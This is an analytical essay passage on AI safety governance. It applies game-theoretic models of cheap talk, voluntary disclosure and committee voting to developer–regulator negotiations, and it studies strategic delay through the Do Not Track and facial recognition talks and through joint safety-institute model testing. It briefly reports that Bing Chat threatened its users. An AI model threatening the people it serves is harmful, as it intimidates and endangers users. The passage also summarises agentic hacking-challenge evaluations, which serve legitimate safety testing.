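Deliberative theorists ask speakers to be sincere, and economists have studied when self-interested speakers would be sincere anyway. They call claims "cheap talk" when listeners cannot check them and they take the speaker no money or effort to make. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They found that the sender will, in effect, report only the range in which the information lies.

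Suppose that a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and that only the developer knows the figure. The regulator wants safeguards that match the risk. The developer wants them 10 points looser, but no looser than that, because a disaster would hurt it too. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 50 would report 40. The regulator knows this, so it cannot believe exact figures.

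The regulator can believe a cruder report, however. If the developer says only whether the risk is below or above 70, the regulator sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for a low report and 85 for a high one. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 wants safeguards of 60, which is 25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. Developers with a lower risk prefer 35 and those with a higher risk prefer 85, so each does best by reporting truthfully.

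If the developer wanted safeguards only 2 points looser than the regulator did, its reports could distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted them 25 or more points looser, no report would be informative. This fits Sobel and Crawford's general finding that two sides can communicate more through talk when their preferences are closer. The ranges are also unequal. In the example, "low" covers 70 points and "high" only 30, so the regulator learns less from a reassuring report than from a worrying one.

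This partly supports the deliberative view. A developer and a regulator who want nearly the same thing can learn a good deal from conversation alone, but a developer and a campaigner who wants its model withdrawn probably cannot, and they will need evidence that both can check.

### Why a developer might disclose without being forced to

When others can check the evidence, a developer can hide a result but cannot falsify it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik traces the study of this case to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. They argued that listeners will assume withheld information is unfavorable, which gives nearly everyone a reason to disclose.

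Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer gains according to the score the public believes it has. If none disclosed, the public would assume the average, 50, for each of them. Every developer with a score above 50 would then want to disclose. Once they did, the average among the rest would be 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and at each lower average, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

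Now suppose that disclosing lowers a developer's payoff by 10, perhaps because it takes staff time or reveals secrets that competitors could use. A developer with a score of t then gets t − 10 if it discloses. If every developer scoring below t stays silent, the public assumes that a silent developer has the average of those scores, t/2. The developer at the borderline does equally well either way, so t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. A developer that scores 19 would get 9 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent, so it stays silent.

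| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Score the public assumes for the silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody scoring above 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Those below 50 | 25 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

Voluntary disclosure therefore reveals the scores of safe developers but not of those the public has most reason to worry about. If disclosure costs 10, the public knows that silent developers score 10 on average, but it cannot tell a 2 from an 18. A mandatory rule would reveal the difference. Developers above 20 would be unaffected because they disclose anyway, but each developer below 20 would have to pay the 10. The case for the rule therefore depends on what other people can do with the information. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy the model that scored 2.

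Governments can also lower the cost of disclosure. If a common format and a secure channel to the regulator cut it from 10 to 2, only developers with scores below 4 would stay silent. This may be easier to agree on than a mandate, although it would still miss the developers with the worst scores.

The argument depends on the public knowing that a developer has a score to disclose. Suppose instead that half of all developers never ran the test, regardless of how safe their models are, and that the public cannot tell which half. Even if disclosure is free, developers with scores below about 41 will stay silent, and the public will assume a score of about 41 for every silent developer, since some of them have no score to hide. A rule that only made developers say which tests they had run would stop those with low scores from passing as untested. California's SB 53 is a partial step toward such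 a rule, since large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part.

This view also assumes that there is one agreed score. A developer that can choose among a dozen tests will publish the flattering results, and readers may not know what it left out. Irregular's easy and "Elite" challenges, for example, would give very different impressions of GPT-6 Astra. Unless the parties first agree on the test, readers cannot tell which missing results should count against a developer.

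### When every member has a veto

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows that committee members can share less information when their decision must be unanimous than under other voting rules. Many people expect them to share more, since each member has to persuade all the others. The paper's example is a jury, but it also fits a committee choosing a safety test.

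Suppose three members must decide whether to replace an old test with a new one. Each has tried the new test privately and seen it work or fail. Two members are cautious and want to switch only if all three trials worked. The third is keen and would switch if even one did. They report their results to each other and then vote, and the old test stays unless all three vote for the new one.

When the keen member's trial fails, her report can change the outcome only if the other two both report success, because otherwise the cautious members will vote no whatever she says. But if both of the other trials succeeded, she wants the new test, so she does best to claim that hers worked too. The lie carries no risk, because if all the trials turn out to have failed, she can still vote no and keep the old test. Her colleagues can work this out, so they have no reason to believe her.

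Majority voting removes the veto that makes lying safe. Suppose that three members do not know whether the others are cautious or keen to adopt a test, and a keen member considers falsely reporting a success. If all three trials failed and the other two members are also keen, her lie would persuade them to adopt a test that nobody would want if they knew the facts, and she could not stop them. This risk can be enough to keep her honest.

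A committee member whose trial failed will not always report it truthfully. By Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula, if she thinks each colleague has a 60% chance of being cautious, she will tell the truth when trials are right 80% of the time but not when they are right 70% of the time. More accurate trials make it more likely that her colleagues' trials also failed, in which case a lie could backfire.

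Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved more generally that, under a unanimity rule, members can be relied on to share everything they know only if they all know they would always agree once they had the same information. The proof assumes that some evidence would persuade everyone and that members agree on which way each piece of evidence points. In practice, people often read the same evidence differently, which would make sharing even harder.

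The Administrative Conference of the United States defined consensus in negotiated rulemaking as the agreement of every interest in the group, unless the members choose another definition at the start. This gives each interest a veto over the group's proposal. Majority voting may not help much in talks on AI either, because it encourages honesty only when members are unsure of each other's biases, and everyone can see what a developer stands to lose from a strict test. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that making people declare their biases before a debate conflicts with getting them to share all they know.

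The problem is much smaller if members can prove their trial results, for example by showing logs, and unanimity may then become the better rule. Under unanimity, a member who wants the new test has no reason to hide her log, because the others would assume that her trial failed and vote no, while a member who prefers the old test can veto the new one without hiding a success. Under majority rule, either member might hide results, and colleagues who do not know which test a member prefers cannot tell what a missing log means. A committee that requires consensus therefore especially needs results that others can check.

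### Unequal expertise and secret models

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else in the talks. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that the AI evaluation specialist Rumman Chowdhury complained at an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". If only developers can judge the evidence, their arguments may prevail because nobody else can answer them.

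Gutmann and Thompson reply that citizens can reasonably rely on experts under two conditions. The experts must explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can understand, and citizens must have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or other experts with reason to criticise them. Third-party evaluators can meet the second condition if they are free to publish unwelcome findings. Speakers at the 2024 workshop thought such evaluators still needed more legal protection, and Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, said auditors lacked protection against retaliation. A small advocacy group could also hire its own expert if the organisers paid for one. Gutmann and Thompson are convincing about what needs to be fixed, but talks that begin before it is fixed will favour the developers.

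Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a developer may say that disclosing its evidence would help criminals or competitors, and the other parties cannot judge that claim without seeing the evidence. Gutmann and Thompson discuss a similar case, the American government's use of secret intelligence to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They think that secret evidence can be legitimate if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. Critics challenged the intelligence and found it inadequate, but only after the war had begun.

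An AI developer could show the full results to a government institute or a vetted evaluator immediately and publish more once the danger has passed. This allows the evidence to be challenged sooner, but only by a small group that the public has to trust. It works less well when the developer releases the model's weights publicly, since nobody can recall the copies if a later review finds that the evidence was weak.

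### Who is missing from the talks

Critics of Habermas argued that the coffee houses and salons he admired as places of public debate had depended on shutting out women and workers without property. AI companies may repeat this exclusion. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten. The documents recommended involving outsiders partly to share power with the communities that AI affects, but companies mostly involved people for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance.

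A deliberative theorist can answer that exclusion breaks the theory's own rules. By Habermas's standard, an agreement is not valid if the people it affects had no chance to contest it. ACUS likewise wanted agencies to announce planned negotiations publicly, so that groups left out could ask to join. But a negotiating group of 15 cannot include everyone whom a frontier model might harm, and Harter thought that negotiation was unsuitable where a few people could not represent all the interests.

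In the early 1990s, an Oregon state commission ranked medical treatments for poor patients mainly by cost and benefit, and placed capping a tooth far above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money. Gutmann and Thompson count this as a success for deliberation, but they acknowledge that the poor citizens the policy would affect most were absent.

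Random samples of the kind Fishkin uses would reach more such people, but the participants still need a connection to someone who makes decisions. A journalist who watched one deliberative poll wrote in *Can We Deliberate Please* (Democracy Journal) that participants did not vote at the end because no political authority was waiting for their judgment. In Oregon, by contrast, a commission and then the legislature had to act on what they had heard.

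### Agreement through vague wording

Parties can also reach consensus by choosing wording that each interprets differently. In the late 1970s the National Coal Policy Project brought industry and environmental groups together, and they agreed on more than 200 recommendations. Harter admired the project but noted that most of the recommendations were too general to serve as regulations. The negotiators also set aside some questions on which their values differed too much.

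AI policy has the same weakness. Many speakers at the 2024 workshop agreed that evaluators needed legal protection, more standardised methods and a shared vocabulary, which they did not yet have. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that arranges outside security testing, used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from the world and "AI safety" to mean protecting the world from AI systems. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, which does similar work, said that software researchers tend to say "security" where AI researchers say "safety". Two parties could sign a promise of "appropriate safety testing" with different tests in mind and discover the difference only after a model had failed one of them.

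Defenders of the deliberative view reply that nobody has to pretend to agree. ACUS asked negotiators to draft the text of a rule, which makes vagueness easier to spot, and to list the points on which they could not reach consensus. Gutmann and Thompson would let a legislature vote on whatever remains. This is sensible advice, but it partly supports the bargaining view, because the remaining points are likely to include the thresholds and remedies that matter most, and votes and power will decide those. A good procedure also cannot stop a party from preferring the vague text, particularly if no deadline forces it to choose.

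## The view that taking part can be a way to delay

Strategic delay means taking part in talks to postpone a decision rather than to shape it. A company that likes the present rules keeps them for as long as the talks last, so it may join without wanting a result. Without a deadline, a party may prefer endless talks to any agreed text, however vague.

Stalling benefits a company only if the talks delay a rule and burden the company less than the rule would. A company can stall without lying if it sends honest experts who raise real problems and nobody tells them to stop. Its aims can also change during the talks. A developer might negotiate seriously at first, then slow down after an election makes a law less likely.

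In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient side gets better terms, but both sides want a deal and lose something by waiting. A company that is stalling, by contrast, gains from the delay itself.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose a testing rule would cost a developer $10 million a month, and talks that delay the rule cost it $0.5 million a month. The developer then saves $9.5 million for each month of talks, or $114 million over a year. An advocacy group on the other side has $1.2 million and spends $0.1 million a month, so it runs out of money after a year.

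A company gains less from delaying a rule that imposes a single cost, because it must still pay that cost eventually and saves only the interest. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, quotes a calculation about American workplace safety standards, which court challenges delayed by two years on average. At 8% interest, an appeal could save an industry $320,000, roughly two years' interest on $2 million and enough to pay for 500 hours of a lawyer's time at $640 an hour. A duty to test every new model is a continuing cost, so developers would have more to gain from postponing it.

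A default rule that takes effect on a set date if the parties have not agreed can remove the gain from delay. The table compares another month of talks with accepting the $10 million rule now.

| Situation | Developer's monthly cost while talks go on | Gain from another month of talks |
|---|---|---|
| No default rule, or its date has not come | $0.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Date has passed, default costs $10 million a month | $10.5 million | −$0.5 million |
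| Date has passed, default costs $12 million a month | $12.5 million | −$2.5 million |

The developer can still delay until the default takes effect. If that date is a year away, the developer can stall until the last week, settle, and keep nearly all of the $114 million. A stricter default may also tempt the other side to stall, since an advocacy group that prefers the $12 million rule can get it by waiting. Legislators can avoid this by choosing a default that both sides dislike, such as a rule that is expensive for developers but protects the public less well than the one under discussion.

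The default also has to take effect on schedule. *Innovation or irrelevance*, the Dutch research group SOMO's critical account of technology lobbying, describes how the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of the AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024. If our developer thinks it has an even chance of getting the default postponed by a year, that chance is worth $57 million to it.

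### When both sides lose by waiting

In other disputes, delay hurts everyone, and each side holds out hoping the other will give in first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Let v be what a side gains if the other gives in first, and c what each side loses for every month that neither gives in. In the symmetric version, v and c are the same for both sides, and both sides know them.

Neither side can plan to quit on a particular day, because the other would wait one day longer. Each must therefore have some chance of quitting at any moment. A side will leave this to chance only if holding on and quitting are equally good for it, so the monthly cost of holding on, c, must equal its gain if the other side quits, v, times the monthly rate at which the other side quits. That rate must be c/v. Since either side can end the contest, it ends at a combined rate of 2c/v and lasts v/(2c) months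 on average.

Suppose two developers want different tests in a shared standard, each would gain $10 million if the other gave in, and waiting costs each $0.5 million a month. The dispute will last ten months on average. If a default rule raises the cost of waiting to $2.5 million a month for each developer, the average falls to two months. In both cases the developers can expect to spend $10 million between them, as much as the winner gains.

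The formula does not apply to the developer that saves $9.5 million a month by talking. Its c is negative, so it never quits. The advocacy group with enough money for a year does best to leave at once and spend the money elsewhere if it knows that the developer can and will outlast it.

### How a party can slow the talks

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research that cast doubt on the risks, then told the public that nobody yet had enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run such a campaign and later broke with the company, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

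A developer can delay regulation especially effectively by asking for more evidence when only the developer could supply it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults, but Casper and his co-authors complain that it never published a report on what had caused them. They add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used in court.

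A party can also reopen a definition that the group has already settled. If thresholds, reporting duties and exemptions depend on the term "frontier model", a new dispute about the term puts all of them in doubt. Requests to revisit a definition are hard to refuse in AI because the technology changes so quickly that there is nearly always something new to discuss.

Flooding the drafters with comments works because American agencies must consider everything they receive, and the law sets no limit on length. Wagner calls the result "information capture". She argues that a party does not have to persuade its opponents if it can wear them down until they give up. For one environmental regulation, staff spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing comments. Decades earlier, the professors Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam had described how a company that wants delay can give an agency more information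 than it can absorb, and bury a damaging fact among irrelevant ones.

In a study of American air pollution rules that Wagner cites, industry sent more than 76% of the comments. Public interest representatives, a category that included state and local regulators, sent about 5% and took part in fewer than half of the rulemakings. On average, officials made more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. These counts do not distinguish padding from useful corrections, and they measure influence rather than delay. Wagner stresses that information capture can happen without anyone intending it, because the legal system rewards everyone for saying too much.

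When a group decides by consensus, a party that does not want an agreed text can keep objecting. It may bring allies so that the objection looks widely shared. If the text still moves forward, the party can argue that the question belongs in another forum, where the work starts again. Legislators sometimes send questions to another forum themselves, as when the EU left details of its AI Act to standards committees, which then fell behind schedule.

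Finally, companies can promise a voluntary scheme and ask legislators to wait and see whether it works. A company that does this resembles Glachant's impatient polluter, which signs an agreement because breaking it later is cheaper than facing a law now. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or its use. They sorted the institutions' responses into six types, one of which combines concessions and delay. That grouping seems right, since a small concession can gain an institution a lot of time.

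### Do Not Track, 2011 to 2019

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, spent more than seven years on a privacy setting called Do Not Track. When the setting is on, the browser sends a signal with each page request asking the site not to track the user. The site decides whether to comply, so the signal works only if websites and advertisers agree on what it means and honour it.

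American advocacy groups proposed a version of the idea in 2007. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, supported it, and browser makers began to add the setting. W3C set up a working group in 2011. For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed participants about what went wrong.

The group included browser makers such as Microsoft and Mozilla, privacy advocates, academics and the advertising industry. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an umbrella body, attended, as did its member trade associations and several of their member companies. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and large non-profit organisations paid $7,900. W3C let in a few "invited experts" for free, but they had to give their own time to meetings that industry lawyers attended as part of their jobs.

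The talks seemed to go well at first. In February 2012 the White House announced that leading internet companies and advertising networks were committing to Do Not Track technology (W3C, 2012). Nearly 90% of companies that deliver advertising based on people's browsing habits had made this commitment, according to Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*, and the DAA aimed to settle the wording in nine months. That April, sixty people met in Washington for three days and left with two proposals that had much in common, a participant wrote in Mozilla's *Zeroing in on DNT:1* (2012).

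But the group had not agreed on what "tracking" was. At a workshop before the talks began, participants had voted by humming and split fairly evenly between all tracking, tracking for targeted advertising only, and something in between. They also disagreed about facts. Shane Wiley of Yahoo thought that scrambling the codes that identify users was enough to make data anonymous. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, replied that somebody could still connect the data to real people.

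In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn on Do Not Track by default. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a setting that few users would turn on, but now they faced losing data on a large share of the public. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, called this a disaster for the talks. In February 2013 Mozilla alarmed advertisers further by announcing that its browser would block many tracking files automatically.

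Mayer resigned that July. In his letter, *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (Mayer, 2013), he counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. The group had postponed its deadline for a nearly final text from January 2012 to April, June and October of that year, and then to July 2013. At least 23 issues were still open. A colleague disagreed with his decision, because the chairs had just taken what the colleague considered the most important step in two years.

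That step was to choose a draft to work from and reject the DAA's rival proposal. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that the DAA's version would have made companies less free to keep the exact addresses of pages a user had visited, but let them go on recording presumed interests such as travel. The DAA left in September. In its letter, reproduced in Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, the DAA complained that after two years the group could not define "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and promised to start its own forum.

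Peter Swire, who had recently resigned as co-chair, replied that the group had spent more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change. He no longer saw a workable way to reach a standard that both sides would support. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group that had taken part, said the work would have finished a year earlier if the big advertising companies had wanted it to.

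Those who stayed completed much of the technical work, and by 2018 every major browser could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Few sites used the system as W3C had defined it. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the notice to members (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the setting from its browser the next month (University of Oxford, *Do Not Track*, 2020).

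### Was it strategic delay?

Some participants thought that companies could use taking part as a way to delay. The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff told Tene and Hughes that industry would benefit most if the group reached no result, since companies could keep tracking people in the meantime. Mayer said it was "trivial to re-raise an issue", and that advertisers filled the group with allies so that any agreement they disliked would be nearly impossible. Both men were on the losing side, however, and Tene and Hughes add that industry was divided. Some companies worried less about the advocates than about rivals who might use the standard to gain an advantage.

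The advertisers' requests can be read as attempts to finish the work or to delay it. In September 2013 they asked W3C to set clear criteria for reopening issues and to make decisions by vote, which would have sped up the work. But they wanted only W3C members to vote, which would have excluded the invited experts, and they objected to the chairs' plan to close one issue a week.

I think many advertisers probably meant their promise of February 2012 and lost interest when Microsoft's default made it far more expensive to keep. Whatever their motives, they had almost nothing to lose by letting the talks drag on, because no rule would take effect if the talks failed. Tene and Hughes recommend holding such talks with formal rulemaking as a backstop, which would work much like a default rule. Mayer noticed that both sides made or hinted at concessions when events outside W3C threatened them, as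 the bargaining view predicts.

### The facial recognition talks

A second, shorter American case began in February 2014, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. Sixteen months later, all the advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. In EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015), nine of them explained that industry representatives could not name a single concrete situation in which a company should have to ask a person's permission first.

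One of the nine, Grant (2015), argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* that companies had no incentive to accept any limit on their business. According to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, another of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, said that most leading companies already asked their customers before turning the technology on, and that the trade associations had taken a weaker position than their members. A trade association may have to defend whichever member has the most to lose, so its position is a poor guide to what most members would accept.

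AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) reports that an industry group insisted consensus was still possible on transparency, data security and control over sharing facial data with outsiders. The group's list left out what the advocates wanted, which was permission before facial recognition is used at all. A year after the walkout, the talks produced recommendations. Grant's organisation, the Consumer Federation of America, dismissed them as "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals" in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016). By leaving, the advocates saved time and withheld their approval from the text, but gave up any chance to improve it.

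### Good reasons to take time

Slow talks do not prove that anybody is stalling. The parties may not know what to do, and a hasty rule can be worse than none. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak standard for one company makes the finished product less safe.

Uncertainty can justify delay, and one can estimate how much. Suppose a testing rule would expire on a fixed date two years from now and nobody could repeal it sooner. It has a 60% chance of bringing a net benefit of $10 million a month and a 40% chance of doing the same amount of harm, perhaps by testing for the wrong thing. Adopting it now is worth $48 million on average. If a three-month study would show whether the rule is beneficial, waiting is worth $126 million on average, because legislators could then adopt it only if it is. It would be worth waiting up to 16 months for that answer. But if the study would settle nothing,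 each month of waiting loses $2 million on average. A careful party should therefore want a specific study with an end date.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before legislators adopt "highly committal" measures. They called for catalogues of risks and possible policies, research on how much AI adds to existing dangers, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

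Casper and colleagues reply that these goals are so vague that nobody could say when researchers had met them, which would let opponents of regulation keep asking for more. They also object that the article did not disclose the company ties of five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta. Their main argument depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers work. Process regulation may, for instance, require developers to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

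Developers might answer that these duties are expensive and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and his co-authors respond that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the new information persuades legislators to go further, democracy is working as it should. I find this convincing for incident reports and basic documentation, but less so for outside assessments that need deep access to a model, which can take a lot of time and expose a lot of confidential information.

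The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani demanded strong evidence for "highly committal" policies, but in the same article he also asked policymakers to investigate transparency requirements. He later helped write the California panel's "trust but verify" report, published a few months before SB 53. Governor Newsom, who signed that law, had also appealed to evidence when he vetoed the 2024 bill. So people who had asked for more evidence helped bring about a disclosure law. Casper and his co-authors show that AI sceptics sometimes sound like defenders of tobacco, but people can use similar words whether or not the evidence is really missing. Their historical examples are also all cases where waiting turned out badly, so we cannot learn from them how often a call for evidence has prevented a bad rule.

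Advocacy groups and governments can also have reasons to delay. An advocacy group that expects a friendlier legislature next year may prefer to keep a weak code unfinished. Governments can call for talks to avoid taking a position, and Mayer suspected that this was why such processes were popular. Organised interests do not always get their way, however. The Tobin Project, a research organisation, concludes that past claims that industries controlled their regulators were often greatly exaggerated. It counts the public comment period among the protections against such control, although Wagner fears that industry will overwhelm everyone else at that stage.

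### Telling delay from care

Motives are hard to observe, but behaviour gives some clues.

| What an observer may see | Why it suggests stalling | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A party asks for more evidence but will not say what finding would change its mind | It can repeat the request after every study | In a new field, even careful researchers may not know what would convince them |
| It holds relevant data and does not share them | It can keep the question open for as long as it likes | The data may be private, or may help criminals |
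| It reopens a settled definition | The drafters must redo work that depends on it | Something may have changed, as when Microsoft switched on Do Not Track |
| It objects to every draft but proposes no wording | It may want no text at all | A small group may have nobody who can draft |
| It sends hundreds of pages just before a deadline | Opponents cannot read them in time | The organisers may have published the draft late |
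| It leaves to start a forum of its own | The work begins again under friendlier rules | The first forum may really have failed |
| It cooperates when a bill advances and slows down when the bill dies | It may be there only to stop the bill | A sincere bargainer would also concede less when the threat fades |

A regulator can learn more about a developer's motives by offering the extra year it asks for, on condition that it reports its test results and incidents in the meantime. A developer that really wants better evidence has good reason to accept, because the reports would supply some of it. One that only wants to keep the present rules would gain less from the delay. Refusal would not prove that the developer is stalling, since an honest developer may fear that its reports will leak or be used in a lawsuit. The regulator could then offer confidentiality and legal protection for the reports,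 and see whether the developer still refuses.

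## Are the parties divided by facts or by interests?

Shared evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, such as whether a test detects a dangerous ability, but settling who should bear the cost of a delayed release takes a concession or somebody with the authority to decide. The deliberative view is therefore most useful if the parties to talks on AI safety mainly disagree about facts, and the bargaining view if their interests conflict.

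Many disputes involve both facts and interests. Suppose that an extra month of outside testing would cost a developer $20 million and might prevent an accident that would do $500 million of harm. A regulator that counts everyone's losses equally wants the delay if the chance of the accident is above 4%. A developer that would have to pay for only a quarter of the harm wants it only if the chance is above 16%. If a study convinces both that the chance is 2%, they will agree to release the model, and if it convinces them that the chance is 20%, they will agree to wait. If it convinces them that the chance is 10%, they will agree on the facts but still disagree about the delay. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would end the disagreement.

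Disagreements about facts should narrow once people see the same evidence, but when interests conflict, people's opinions should depend on what they stand to gain or lose. People can also differ over values. For example, two graders with nothing at stake may read the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether it is harmful.

### What experts say they want

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey on what companies should do if they are trying to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Of the 92 experts asked, 51 replied, mostly from AI companies, universities and civil society. They rated 50 possible practices on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties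 audit their models. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised these figures. An expert could endorse outside audits without deciding who chooses the auditor or what happens if the model fails. The average ratings for some practices also differed between groups:

| Practice | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
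|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the government before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Let AI companies scrutinise one another | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

The responses only partly fit the idea that company staff were protecting their employers. They were the least keen on telling the government, but the most keen on opening their models to rivals and researchers and on the listed practices overall. With 25 respondents from companies and 13 from each of the other two groups, none of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, but company staff's higher overall average was.

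The respondents also answered anonymously, as individuals picked for their knowledge of AI safety and governance. A company's safety researcher may sincerely want audits that the company's lawyers will resist in a negotiation. The survey is therefore better evidence of agreement among experts than among companies.

Unlike an ordinary survey, a Delphi study gives experts a chance to reconsider. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again. Most Delphi studies aim for a single group judgement, but a "policy Delphi" uses the rounds to map disagreements.

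For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance between April and June 2024. They invited 203 people; 22 answered the first round, 19 the second, and 12 both. Nearly all respondents were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. Three came from industry, and only one of them answered the second round.

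Ojanen and colleagues defined consensus by how close together the answers were. They called it high if about 80% of the answers fell on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale, medium at 70% and low at 60%. One of the two points can be the neutral one, so answers from people with no clear opinion can count as consensus. For example, they reported high consensus that severe safety restrictions on larger models were "neutral to unlikely" in the next few years, but half of the answers in that range were "neutral".

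About 81% of the experts thought it likely that over the next decade AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 84% thought it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the EU's AI Act. They were divided on whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the risks of the most advanced models, and on whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI.

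The experts also rejected the statement that the EU should "continue to rely on industry self-regulation". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 1.95, and 80% disagreed. However, the statement gave technical standards and codes of practice as examples of self-regulation, although both can be backed by law. When Ojanen and colleagues asked separately how important it was to develop standards with industry to keep the AI Act up to date, the average was 3.56 out of 5. The experts probably objected more to leaving companies in charge than to codes and standards themselves, and a panel with more people from industry might have objected less.

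Ojanen and colleagues did not send participants the full results of the first round, and they let new experts join for the second. This made sense for collecting a wide range of opinions, but we cannot tell from the study whether experts changed their minds after reading each other's reasons. Both surveys also predate the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and neither measures what experts think now that models can break into hardened networks without help.

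### Testing the same model together

Joint tests are better evidence of whether disagreements shrink, because several organisations examine the same model and then compare results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a late-2024 pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B.

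One disagreement between three institutes was purely factual, and sharing evidence resolved most of it. They had tested a model on the same set of school maths problems, and the scores ranged from 89.9% at Singapore's institute to 96.4% at the American one. The institutes then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

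When three institutes tested a model on reading, the British one measured a score of 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the American one 82.7. None of them had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two had deliberately kept theirs basic. The institutes explained the gap by comparing methods, but it remained because the score depends on how hard the tester tries to get a good performance out of the model.

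Nobody's business depended on that reading score, but a technical choice about prompts would set the parties' interests against each other once a legal duty depended on it. Suppose a rule restricted any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. With results like these, the American method would trigger the rule and the other two would not. A developer would then have a reason to argue for basic prompts, while a cautious regulator could reply that criminals will refine their prompts too.

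The choice of test can matter more than how it is run. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), the British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, varying one setting at a time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and that letting the models process more text hardly helped. One model solved 67.5% of the easier set and 10.5% of the harder one. A negotiator who wants a lenient rule would gain more by arguing about which challenges to use than about the settings.

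Some of the errors in that exercise were much simpler. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Anyone who can read the logs can find a fault like this, whichever side they are on.

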